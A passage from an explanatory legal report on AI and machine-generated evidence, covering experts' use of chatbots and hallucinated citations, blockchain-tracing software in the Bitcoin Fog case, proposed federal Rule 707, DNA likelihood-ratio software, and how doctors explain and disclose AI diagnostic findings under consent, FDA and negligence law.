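Glenn let Faraj testify in person because Faraj had years of experience with cryptocurrencies and there was no jury to confuse. Faraj could answer questions about his own views, but those views did not help Davis. He agreed with the opposing expert that CEL had no intrinsic value on the day of the filing, and he had not put a price on whatever speculative value remained. Glenn approved the settlement at $0.25.

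Courts have long refused to let one expert "parrot" another's opinion, and Drug & Device Law Blog argues that repeating a chatbot's opinion is no different. That argument fits Faraj's report well, but it fits *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a 2025 case about a hammer, much less well. After writing his report, the plaintiff's expert in that case asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to its handle, and was "quite amazed" that its answer matched his own. The judge saw no problem, because the expert's opinion came from his decades of experience. Like Ranson, he used a chatbot for confirmation, but he could explain his opinion without it.

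### Invented articles in expert reports

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) to influence elections. The state's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who directs a social media research lab. Hancock had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to help draft the declaration. Two of the academic articles he cited did not exist, and a third had the wrong authors.

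In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Hancock explained in detail how he had come to cite fake sources. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called his explanation helpful, thorough and plausible, and accepted that he had not done so on purpose. She still excluded his evidence and refused to consider a corrected version. Hancock had signed the original under penalty of perjury without running the reference-checking software he typically uses for academic articles.

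Provinzino based the decision on Hancock's credibility. She declined to do a full *Daubert* analysis because the case was only at the preliminary injunction stage, where a court considers a temporary order before trial and the rules of evidence are looser. She also acknowledged that Hancock's claims might be accurate. But references are among the few parts of an expert's report that a non-specialist can check, and a judge who finds them false has less reason to trust the parts she can't. This supports excluding all of his claims over three references, though doing so may look harsh, particularly as he admitted the errors promptly. The state still had a second expert on the same subjects, whose declaration Provinzino admitted.

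Other courts have been more lenient. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025) point out in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* that the consequences for an expert range from a mild admonishment to complete exclusion. When music publishers sued the AI company Anthropic, one of its experts cited a real article with a false title and the wrong authors. A person had found the article through Google, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude had garbled the details while formatting the citation. The judge struck out one paragraph of the expert's report, but she also held the error against the expert's overall credibility.

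A federal court in Tacoma, Washington, went much further in August 2026, excluding an expert over citations hallucinated by AI. Joann LeDoux, a nurse, had sued the supplement company Outliers, claiming that the Army court-martialled her after she took tainted supplements. In February her lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, published by the state bar association, reports that the lawyer eventually conceded she had helped prepare the expert reports, and that the false citations came from two AI tools she said she did not understand how to use. The experts had apparently not verified the citations either.

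The judge held that the invented articles made one expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702, and repeated Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. Without that expert, LeDoux did not have enough evidence to go to trial, so the judge dismissed her claims and barred her from bringing them again. Her lawyer was sanctioned $3,000, according to Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026).

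Rule 26 allows a lawyer to help with an expert's report, but the expert has to be able to defend it. Provinzino suggested that the reasonable inquiry Rule 11 requires of lawyers may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI and what they did to verify its output.

### The software that traced Bitcoin Fog

Prosecutors in Washington, D.C., had a much better answer when the defence called their experts' software "junk science". They had accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from, and of laundering about $400 million through it. Two of the prosecution's experts, Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of the tracing company Chainalysis, relied on Chainalysis's program Reactor.

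Every bitcoin transaction appears on a public ledger, which identifies the parties only by strings of letters and numbers called addresses. Reactor groups addresses that seem to belong to the same owner, mainly by finding addresses that fund the same payment. If a payment of 5 bitcoin draws 2 from address A and 3 from address B, the payer needed both addresses' private keys, which work like passwords, so A and B probably have one owner. If B later makes a joint payment with address C, C joins the group. Reactor also looks for patterns of behaviour typical of a particular service, and uses outside information such as court documents and leaked data to put names to groups. The government's experts used Reactor to help link more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog.

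The main rule can fail because some services deliberately combine several people's payments into one transaction. Chainalysis and its competitors have tried to develop ways to detect such transactions, according to an extract from the court's reasoning published in The Volokh Conspiracy.

Judge Randolph Moss held hearings over the summer of 2023 and gave his reasons in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He accepted that specialists had not reviewed all of Reactor's rules and that Chainalysis kept no central record of errors. He still found substantial evidence that the program was highly reliable and, if anything, cautious. Someone could also check its results for a particular group by hand against the public ledger, though this would take hours.

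Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes the foundation the prosecution laid. Scholl had used Reactor since 2016 and testified that the records investigators demanded from cryptocurrency exchanges consistently matched its attributions. Reactor also correctly attributed undercover agents' transactions with Bitcoin Fog, and Scholl confirmed the results by tracing the transactions by hand. Competing software gave similar, though slightly different, groupings. Sterlingov's own pretrial testimony agreed with the links Reactor had drawn between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts.

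The prosecution also had a figure from a cooperating defendant, who had reviewed a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146 per cent of them to be correct. If the same rate applied to 900,000 addresses, about 770 would be wrong. But a review of grouped addresses can find only those that Reactor wrongly included, not those it missed. This was also a single review, by someone who may have hoped for leniency. Investigators check Reactor's attributions every day, so Chainalysis could presumably have counted the errors and published a proper error rate.

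The defence had other reasonable complaints. Fortune (2024) reported that its expert Jonelle Still, who worked for a competing tracing company, called the attributions "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees the industry. Chainalysis also resisted requests for its source code, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street-backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial*. Moss answered that the defence had received extensive information about how Reactor works and could test its results. This is a fair answer for the main rule, which anyone can apply to the ledger, but it is less convincing for attributions that depend on information only Chainalysis holds.

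Besides the Reactor evidence, prosecutors had online forum posts, internet address records and material found in Sterlingov's possession. A jury convicted him in March 2024. According to *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* (Keely, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable.

### What an adequate answer would contain

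An expert needs to be able to say what went into the software, which version produced the result, how it has been tested, how often it errs and what else supports the result. Moss did not require the experts to explain Reactor's source code.

Ranson could have dealt with the first two points by keeping a file on his cross-check. The file needed the inputs (the exact wording of his question and his assumptions about dates, dividends, fees and taxes), the name of the model, the date he used it and a copy of the answer. Companies change their chatbots often, so the same question might go to a different model by the time of the trial. Schopf's experiment also shows that no one could reproduce the answer from the question alone. Lawyers may still argue about how much of the file the other side can see, because Rule 26 protects drafts of an expert's report, but that seems a poor reason to withhold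 the source of a number.

Validation means testing the software on problems that resemble the one in the case and have known answers. In 2022, a judge in a lawsuit over a data breach at the hotel company Marriott rejected an expert's model because the expert had only his own untested conclusion that it suited the facts. An error rate should come with the number and type of tests behind it. If Ranson had run 100 similar calculations through Copilot and found no mistakes, he could have said with 95 per cent confidence only that the true error rate was below about 3 per cent. Those tests would not have measured how well Copilot estimates rents in the Bahamas.

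Ranson could most easily have solved his problem by calculating the figure himself from the fund's published returns in a spreadsheet. He would have had no need to mention Copilot's answer. Scholl could not trace 900,000 addresses by hand, so he had to check some of the links himself and rely on tests of the software for the rest. A court needs to know more about a program's error rate when the expert can check less of its output.

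Drug & Device Law Blog would go further and exclude AI-generated expert reports unless someone can validate how the algorithms themselves work, which the blog understands to be impossible for most large language models. This is stricter than *Daubert*, but it is persuasive for a long report like Faraj's, because such a report makes hundreds of separate claims about prices, dates and the features of a token, and no single error rate covers them all. An expert who wants to rely on such a report has to check each claim that matters against its source.

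## Machine evidence offered to a court without an expert

Suppose a police technician uploads a still from a shop's security camera to a facial recognition program. The program returns a name, and the prosecutor offers a printout of the result as evidence that the defendant was in the shop. The technician can tell the court which photograph she uploaded and how she ran the search. She does not know how the program compares faces or how often it picks the wrong person, and the prosecutor has not called anyone who does.

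If an expert had relied on the same match, a federal judge would have tested its reliability under Rule 702. That rule governs expert witnesses, so it may not apply without one. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the other rules of evidence don't fill this gap. The hearsay rule keeps out much of what people said outside court because the other side could not cross-examine them, but it probably does not cover a program's output, even though a program can't be cross-examined either.

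The authentication rules apply, but they are easy to satisfy. A party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party claims it is, and a written certificate can meet that standard for computer output. The certificate would show that the page came from the program, but not that the match is correct.

### The wording of proposed Rule 707

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. An earlier *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2025), gives the published text, which is two sentences long.

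The rule applies when "machine-generated evidence is offered without an expert witness". The committee rejected the narrower term "machine learning", partly because it wanted to cover sophisticated software whether or not it learns from data. The rule would still apply to the match despite the technician's testimony, since she is not an expert on the program.

The evidence must also be such that it "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness", so the judge has to imagine a person giving the same information from the witness stand. Anyone could read out a list of calls copied from a phone, but only an expert could infer from the calls who was running a drug ring. If the evidence meets both conditions, the judge "may admit the evidence only if it satisfies the requirements of Rule 702". The prosecutor would have to show that, more likely than not, the match came from sufficient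 data and a reliable method, reliably applied to this photograph.

The rule's second sentence exempts "the output of simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales. The committee considered exempting machines that the public can use and knows to be reliable, but it decided that this test was too vague and that public opinion should not determine what the rule covers. The word "simple" is not much clearer. A breath-alcohol tester, for example, is small and familiar, but it estimates a driver's blood alcohol by assuming a standard ratio between alcohol in the breath and in the blood.

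### From publication to further study

The committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, agreed in June. The public could comment from 15 August 2025 until 16 February 2026.

In its papers for the May 2026 meeting, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported more than 70 written comments on the proposed rule and two hearings, on 15 and 29 January. The minutes of that meeting list 59 comments received by the deadline, so the higher figure perhaps includes late ones. Of the 59, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

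On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. Members preferred a redraft but wanted to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers before publishing it. In June the Standing Committee took no action and left the proposal for further study. The redraft differs from the published rule in several ways:

| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated | A product of artificial intelligence |
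| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts a judge may accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps |
| Expert to show reliability | Not mentioned | Ordinarily required |
| Notice to the other side | Not mentioned | Required |

Under the redraft, the expert would have to satisfy the judge before trial but might never appear before the jury. The committee also had a version that required an expert at trial, but that version would have added almost nothing to Rule 702.

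The committee planned to test the redraft at a conference in the autumn, with one panel of AI experts and another of trial lawyers. U.S. Courts' official calendar, *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*, lists a meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 but not what happened there. Draft minutes normally go to the Standing Committee, which next meets on 5 January 2027.

The most useful account so far, the law firm Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), confirms that the panels took place and reports that the speakers struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. They also discussed another draft rule, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes. Representatives of OpenAI and Meta worried about how courts would tell whether audio and video are authentic.

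Deepfakes raise a different question from Rule 707, which covers evidence that everyone agrees a machine produced. With an alleged deepfake, the party offering the recording claims that it is real. Under the draft Rule 901(c), a party who alleges a deepfake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated the item with AI. The other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had encountered a deepfake challenge.

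The prospects for both rules look poor. Baker Botts thought the committee was split, and in early November *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Too broad, too early or too lenient

The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, objected that the published rule could impose tougher standards on location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. National Law Review calls this a slippery-slope argument, but most commenters also thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and the committee replaced the term. The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, still objected that many tools used in court combine AI with other technology, and that the new definition of AI differed from the one her department uses. The October panels had similar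 trouble, which suggests her objection was sound.

Shapiro also argued that the rule was premature. The department would prefer to have no Rule 707, since judges can already require an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence. A witness reported in testimony for the January hearing that a search of the case law had found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026).

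Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, replied that defenders are already seeing AI evidence of this kind. She did not object to a plain copy of a phone's contents, but she said that an AI tool does an expert's work when investigators use it to find patterns or infer relationships in that copy. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also told the committee that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Both sides may be right about what they have seen, because the witness looked for generative AI, which leaves out most facial recognition, and a search of published decisions misses evidence that the defence never challenged or that led to a guilty plea.

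The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, had the opposite worry. Its *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) calls the goal laudable but argues that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. A rule that explains how to offer machine evidence without an expert could encourage lawyers to go without one to save the fee. The committee added to its explanatory note that it did not intend this, and then made an expert the ordinary requirement.

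The objection also depends on the assumption that courts would otherwise exclude such evidence. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, observed that a judge can already admit an analytical conclusion from phone software through a lay witness, without any Rule 702 scrutiny. Even the published version was an improvement on that.

Some witnesses wanted standards for AI that were independent of Rule 702. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that the same software would then face one test when an expert relied on it and another when it was offered without one. He cited *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, in which the judge excluded a damages expert's opinion because the expert could not explain how a program had scored the importance of patents. Capra thought a party should obviously have to prove as much when it offers the score with no expert. This is persuasive,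 but it does not solve the problem of cost, which several critics raised. A party with little money may be unable to hire someone to defend a reliable program or challenge a bad one.

### DNA software

Courts faced a version of this problem long before chatbots, when crime laboratories began using software to interpret mixed DNA. A swab from the grip of a gun may hold DNA from three people. The laboratory examines about 20 places in the DNA where people differ, and at each place a person has two variants, one from each parent. In a mixture the variants overlap, and some may be too faint to detect. An analyst working by eye often cannot tell which variants came from whom.

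Probabilistic genotyping software considers a large number of possible combinations and calculates how well each would account for the laboratory's data. It reports a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed ÷ probability of the data if an unknown person contributed instead

Suppose that 2 per cent of the population have the same pair of variants as the suspect at one place in the DNA. After analysing the mixture, the software gives a 60 per cent probability that the contributor had that pair. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.02, or 30, so the data are 30 times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. If a second place gives a ratio of 10 and a third gives 0.5, which counts slightly against the suspect, the combined ratio is 30 × 10 × 0.5, or 150. Over 20 places, the product can run into the billions.

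Juries can easily misread a likelihood ratio of 1,000 as odds of 1,000 to 1 that the suspect left the DNA. If, before the test, he and 10,000 other people were equally likely to have left it, the odds after the test that he did are 1,000 to 10,000, a probability of about 9 per cent.

The multiplication also magnifies the effects of small choices. An analyst may have to tell the software how many people contributed, and the programmers have to decide how it treats faint signals. If one of those choices lowered the ratio at each of 20 places by a fifth, the final figure would be about 87 times smaller. Nobody can look up the correct ratio for a real crime scene sample, because the ratio depends on the assumptions in the model.

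Testers can still use mixtures they have made themselves to check whether the software gives high ratios to people whose DNA is in the mixture and low ones to people whose DNA is not. They can also compare a mixture with thousands of unrelated profiles and count how many score 1,000 or above. If the ratios are sound, no more than about one non-contributor in 1,000 should score that high. But checking a claimed ratio of a billion directly would take far more profiles than any laboratory has.

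Two state court decisions about one such program, TrueAllele, are usually cited for different approaches to its source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. Lawyers generally describe *State v. Pickett* (2021) as a New Jersey appeals court ruling that a defendant who shows a specific need for the code may have his experts examine it before a hearing on the software's reliability. A court order would protect the company's secrets, and the defence could also see records such as bug reports and change logs. The court did not find the software unreliable.

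*People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which New York's highest court accepted the same software, is usually cited for the view that a court can find a program generally accepted without giving the defence its code. The defendant had also argued that he could not confront his accuser without the code. On the usual reading, his right was satisfied because the program's developer testified and the defence could question him.

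*Pickett* seems the better approach where the company's main objection is secrecy, because a protective order keeps the code confidential. But an expert who reads the code may find an error that did not affect the result in the case. The defence would learn more if it could also correct the error, rerun the sample and compare the ratios.

Rule 707 would not have applied to either case, since both prosecutions had an expert. The published wording would have covered a DNA likelihood ratio that a technician printed out without an expert, but it is unclear whether the redraft would. The redraft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions", and a likelihood ratio is arguably none of these.

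### The right to confront a witness

The Sixth Amendment gives a person accused of a crime the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". The prosecution generally cannot use a testimonial statement (roughly, one made to help prove a crime) unless the person who made it comes to court or the defence has already had a chance to question them. This right does not apply in civil cases.

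The analyst who did a laboratory test may have left the laboratory by the time of the trial. This happened in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), where the prosecution instead called a colleague who had not done any of the testing on the suspected drugs. He described the analyst's notes to the jury and then gave his own opinion, which matched hers.

Arizona's courts had allowed an expert to relay another analyst's notes on the theory that he was only explaining the basis for his opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that theory because the notes supported his opinion only if they were true, so the prosecution was using the analyst's statements to prove the facts in them. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the notes were testimonial.

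Lower courts disagree about how broadly the decision applies. According to Furman, a majority of them seem to think that an expert may not rely on an absent analyst's testimonial report, even if the jury never hears its contents. That conflicts with Federal Rule of Evidence 703, which allows experts to rely on inadmissible material. The committee expects the Supreme Court to settle the question and has put off any amendment.

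A printed likelihood ratio depends on people as well as software. One analyst labelled the swab, another may have decided that three people contributed DNA, and someone chose the software's settings. If they recorded those choices for the prosecution, *Smith* gives the defence a strong argument that they should appear in court. *Smith* is much less help in challenging the calculation. A program cannot testify under oath, although in *Wakefield* there was at least a developer to answer for it. If the only witness is the technician, the defendant can fully exercise his right to confront her and still learn nothing about how the program calculated the ratio.

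### Questioning a program through records, tests and code

In the redraft's explanatory note, the committee suggests that judges ask whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. It also suggests that they find out which records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access to the system.

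For the facial recognition match, the records may be the most revealing. They could show whether the technician sharpened or cropped the image before uploading it, what confidence score the program gave the match, and which other names it returned. If the defendant came fourth on the list, the defence lawyer has a good argument that doesn't depend on how the program works, but can make it only if the system kept the list.

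A low error rate in tests on passport photographs is weak evidence of how accurately a program will match a grainy image taken from above. Larger searches also produce more false matches. If a program wrongly matches one pair of faces in 100,000 and the police search 5 million photographs, they should expect about 50 false matches.

Reading a program's code helps the defence more in some cases than in others. DNA software follows formulas that its programmers wrote, so a reader can compare them with the published method. A facial recognition program built on a neural network depends mostly on millions of numbers learned in training, and the defence would learn very little from reading them. It would learn more by testing the program, which is perhaps the closest it can come to cross-examining it. The defence could run the program on other photographs of the defendant, and of people who look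 like him, and see whose names come back.

Under the committee's draft note, if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. A party could still succeed with validation studies that show a low error rate. The December 2025 draft required the party to show how the machine was trained. By May 2026 the committee had added that the party must do so "through an expert".

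A court can learn most of what it needs to know from a program's logs and from tests, but someone has to understand the logs, judge whether the tests fit the case and design new runs. If the side offering the evidence has no expert, this work falls to the opponent. Some defendants will have a lawyer who can pay for it, but for the rest, access to the records and code will be of little use unless the court also pays for an expert.

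## Doctors who must explain an AI finding to a patient, and later to a court

A patient has no expert of her own to question a machine's finding, so she has to ask her doctor. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software flags a nodule, or small lump, on a CT scan of a patient's lung. The software gives an 87 per cent probability of cancer and a heat map of the parts of the image it weighted most heavily. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that she cannot explain how it reached its conclusion.

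### What the score and the heat map tell the doctor

If the software is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 nodules with a score of 87 per cent turn out to be malignant. That may not hold at the doctor's own clinic. Suppose the developer built the software on scans in which half the nodules were malignant, but at the clinic only 1 in 20 is. A probability of 87 per cent is odds of about 6.7 to 1. In the developer's scans, the odds were even before considering the nodule's appearance, so its appearance multiplied them by 6.7. At the clinic the odds start at 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 6.7 gives about 0.35 to 1, or a probability of 26 per cent. This assumes that malignant nodules look much the same in both places, and that benign ones do too. A careful developer would adjust for the difference, but the doctor can't tell from the score whether anyone has.

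She also can't tell from the score how many cancers the software misses, how fast this one might grow or whether the patient is fit for surgery.

Heat maps are probably most useful when they highlight the wrong area. If the bright area covers a rib or a surgical clip, the doctor has good reason to distrust the score. If it covers the nodule, she learns very little, because she already knew where the nodule was and still can't tell whether its size, edge or density affected the score.

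### An answer she could give

Ankolekar suggests that a useful explanation for patients could cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main limitations, and the other options. The list leaves out the doctor's own reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the recommendation, which the patient probably needs most.

Suppose the nodule measures 14 millimetres, measured 9 millimetres a year ago and has an uneven edge. The patient has scarring from an old infection, and the developer tested the software on few people with scarred lungs. The doctor might say:

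> "The software learned from scans of people whose diagnoses were already known, and it scores this spot as very likely to be cancer. I can't tell you exactly what it picked up on. It has had little testing in people with scarring like yours, so I take the score as a warning and not as an exact figure. I'm also worried because the spot has grown by about half in a year and its edge is uneven, though neither proves it is cancer. A biopsy would probably tell us, but the needle can make part of the lung collapse. We could do another type of scan first, or wait three months and repeat this one, but if it is cancer, waiting gives it time to grow."

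The doctor can support every sentence of this. She measured the growth herself on two scans, and she admits what she doesn't know about the software. Saying that the computer had detected the uneven edge would sound like a better answer, but it would be much harder to defend because she has no way of knowing whether it is true.

A doctor's reasons are independent of the AI score only if she would have reached them without it. Ankolekar cites a study of mammogram readers in which wrong AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists more likely to reach the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who writes down her own reading before seeing the software's result can be more confident that she isn't just finding reasons to agree with it.

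More technical detail would probably not help the patient. Between 22 and 58 per cent of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information, according to figures Ankolekar cites, and patients who receive too much of it tend to leave the decision to the doctor. Ankolekar would judge an explanation by whether the patient can afterwards say what the system recommended, how certain it was and what else she could do. This test is sensible and easy to carry out, since the doctor can ask her.

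### Whether consent requires a mention of AI

Informed consent requires a doctor to explain what a treatment involves, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives before treating a patient, and the patient must agree freely. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors in England have had to disclose the risks that a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) that failing to disclose such a risk may be negligent if the patient would have chosen differently. Some American states use a similar test, and others base the duty on what a reasonable doctor would have disclosed.

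These rules mainly concern the treatment. The doctor must warn the patient that a biopsy can collapse part of her lung, but doesn't normally have to list the textbooks, colleagues and instruments behind the recommendation. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) reports law professor Sara Gerke's view that current US consent law usually doesn't require doctors to disclose their use of AI to patients. She makes exceptions where the patient asks directly or where an AI tool plays a material role in a procedure.

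Ankolekar's patient should get a truthful answer to her question. But she could ask only because she knew about the software, and a right to an answer is of little use to patients who don't. Disclosure might also change a patient's decision. Someone who learns that the developer hardly tested the software on people like her may want a second radiologist to look at the scan. Gerke's team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who felt that patients should know about the AI, particularly if following or rejecting its advice could change the outcome.

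The main objection is that hospitals use AI for many minor tasks, such as sharpening images and typing up notes, and patients would soon stop reading notices about all of them. Gerke's answer is proportionate transparency, in which doctors disclose more as the system plays a larger part in the diagnosis or treatment. Under that approach, the doctor should mention the nodule score even if the patient doesn't ask, because it is one of the reasons for her biopsy. If the doctor didn't mention it and she sued, she might still lose, since she would generally have to show that she would have refused the biopsy had she known about the score. That would be difficult because the nodule had grown by half in a year.

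Some states have passed disclosure laws. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages to patients about their clinical information. Each message must say that AI generated it and tell the patient how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed are exempt. The law doesn't cover the nodule score, because the software classifies images and the doctor delivers the news herself.

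Texas has gone further with a law, in force since September 2025, that requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. They must therefore disclose their use of AI even when they have reviewed its output. A doctor who works for a medical AI company complained in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that states are sending conflicting signals about medical AI, and these two laws support the complaint.

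California's exception is reasonable when the professional reads the message properly, because she adopts it as her own. But a busy doctor may approve a message after a two-second glance, and the patient can't tell whether she read it properly. European data protection law has a similar weakness. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation protects people against decisions "based solely on automated processing", and includes a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. Most medical AI falls outside it because a doctor formally makes the decision. Ankolekar calls this a paradox, since the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation.

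Ankolekar has more hope for the EU's AI Act, and reads it as requiring those who use high-risk systems to explain the resulting decisions to the people affected. But the Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, covers only systems listed in Annex III, and that list generally leaves out diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as National Law Review reported in July 2026. For now, European patients may have to rely mostly on the ordinary law of consent.

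### Decision software outside device regulation

American law also gives a clinician's review a great deal of weight when it decides which software needs government oversight. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much medical software, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, explains the four criteria. To escape regulation as a device, software must meet all of them:

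1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

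The nodule software fails the first criterion, and a better explanation would not change that. The guidance lists software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule as an example of a device. The exclusion matters more for software that works from text, such as a program that reads a patient's records and suggests a drug.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. The biggest change is for software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, developers had to offer a list of options even when only one made clinical sense. The FDA still reads the law that way, but it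 no longer intends to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other criteria. A program may now suggest a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA doesn't explain in the guidance how a developer should decide that only one option is appropriate.

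A program may also turn a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the draft. A program that analyses the scan itself is a device, so a hospital could have two programs that recommend the same biopsy, and the FDA would oversee only one of them.

In 2022 the FDA excluded urgent uses under the third criterion. It still excludes them, but now under the fourth, reasoning that a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device under either version.

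The guidance mentions AI techniques as one method that a developer might have to summarise for the doctor, but it doesn't explain how a chatbot for clinicians, for instance, could meet the criteria. Covington also notes that the FDA presented the guidance as focused on AI, but goes slightly too far in saying that it doesn't address AI at all.

### Whether a doctor can review an opaque model

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients the data came from and how well the software performed in clinical studies. This is a model-level explanation. The FDA also wants information about the individual patient, including any missing data and how the software applied its logic to that patient's case, which is closer to a case-level explanation.

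Software that applies published guidelines can provide both. One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatments for kidney failure, names the guidelines it uses and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A doctor who doubts the recommendation can read the guideline.

In another example, a program suggests what to do after a patient's annual mammogram, using her records and the radiologist's report. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 hospitals or clinics. The program fails the fourth criterion because the doctor doesn't know exactly which information it uses, whether the developer tested it on separate data from a suitable mix of patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

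The developer could supply all of that without making the model less opaque, by listing the inputs, publishing results by hospital and breast density, and attaching a SHAP breakdown of the kind a lender might use. The guidance leaves some doubt about whether that would be enough. The doctor would know that the patient's age and family history had raised the score, but not whether the model was right to weigh them as it did. She could still review the evidence that the software generally works and look for her own evidence about the patient. Both are useful, but neither quite amounts to reviewing the basis for the recommendation.

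An opaque program that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its developer has to satisfy the FDA's requirements for that type of device. A program that passes may reach doctors without any FDA review, so the doctor who can in theory check it may be the main safeguard. Applying the criterion generously to opaque models would be a mistake, because it would replace the FDA's own check with one that doctors may not be able to carry out.

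### Opacity in negligence law

Suppose the doctor disagrees with the score, the nodule turns out to be cancer and the patient sues. The patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the patient harm. An English court starts from *Bolam* (1957), under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the opinion must have a logical basis. In the United States, juries usually hear experts from both sides and decide what a reasonable doctor would have done.

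Berz argues that a doctor does not automatically breach her duty by refusing to defer to a system that outperforms the average doctor, because the legal test is what a human decision-maker could reasonably understand and act on in the circumstances. In her view, a doctor has a duty to use or follow an AI system only if the institution has endorsed it and she has enough information about both the tool and the particular output to make an informed judgement. This protects a doctor who overrules an 87 per cent score that nobody can explain to her. It also gives hospitals an incentive to find out more about the software before they buy it.

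Opacity can also hurt patients in court. If the software gives a cancerous nodule a low score and the doctor relies on it, the patient may struggle to prove that the doctor's reliance was unreasonable, because she can't show what went wrong inside the software. Berz argues that English courts may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep or disclose it. A hospital that deleted the score and the heat map, and can't say which version of the software it was running, should not benefit from the missing evidence.

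This is persuasive when records have been lost. It helps less with a neural network's reasons, because even the developer may not know them, and a court can hardly blame a hospital for failing to keep a record that never existed. The patient would then have to argue that the hospital should not have used the software at all, with evidence about how it was tested and on whom.

English courts also expect a doctor who departs from established clinical guidelines to explain why. A judge might come to expect the same of a doctor who rejects advice from software her hospital has told her to use.

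In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics that there had been no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim. Researchers have therefore used invented cases to study how jurors might react.

### Four versions of a chemotherapy case

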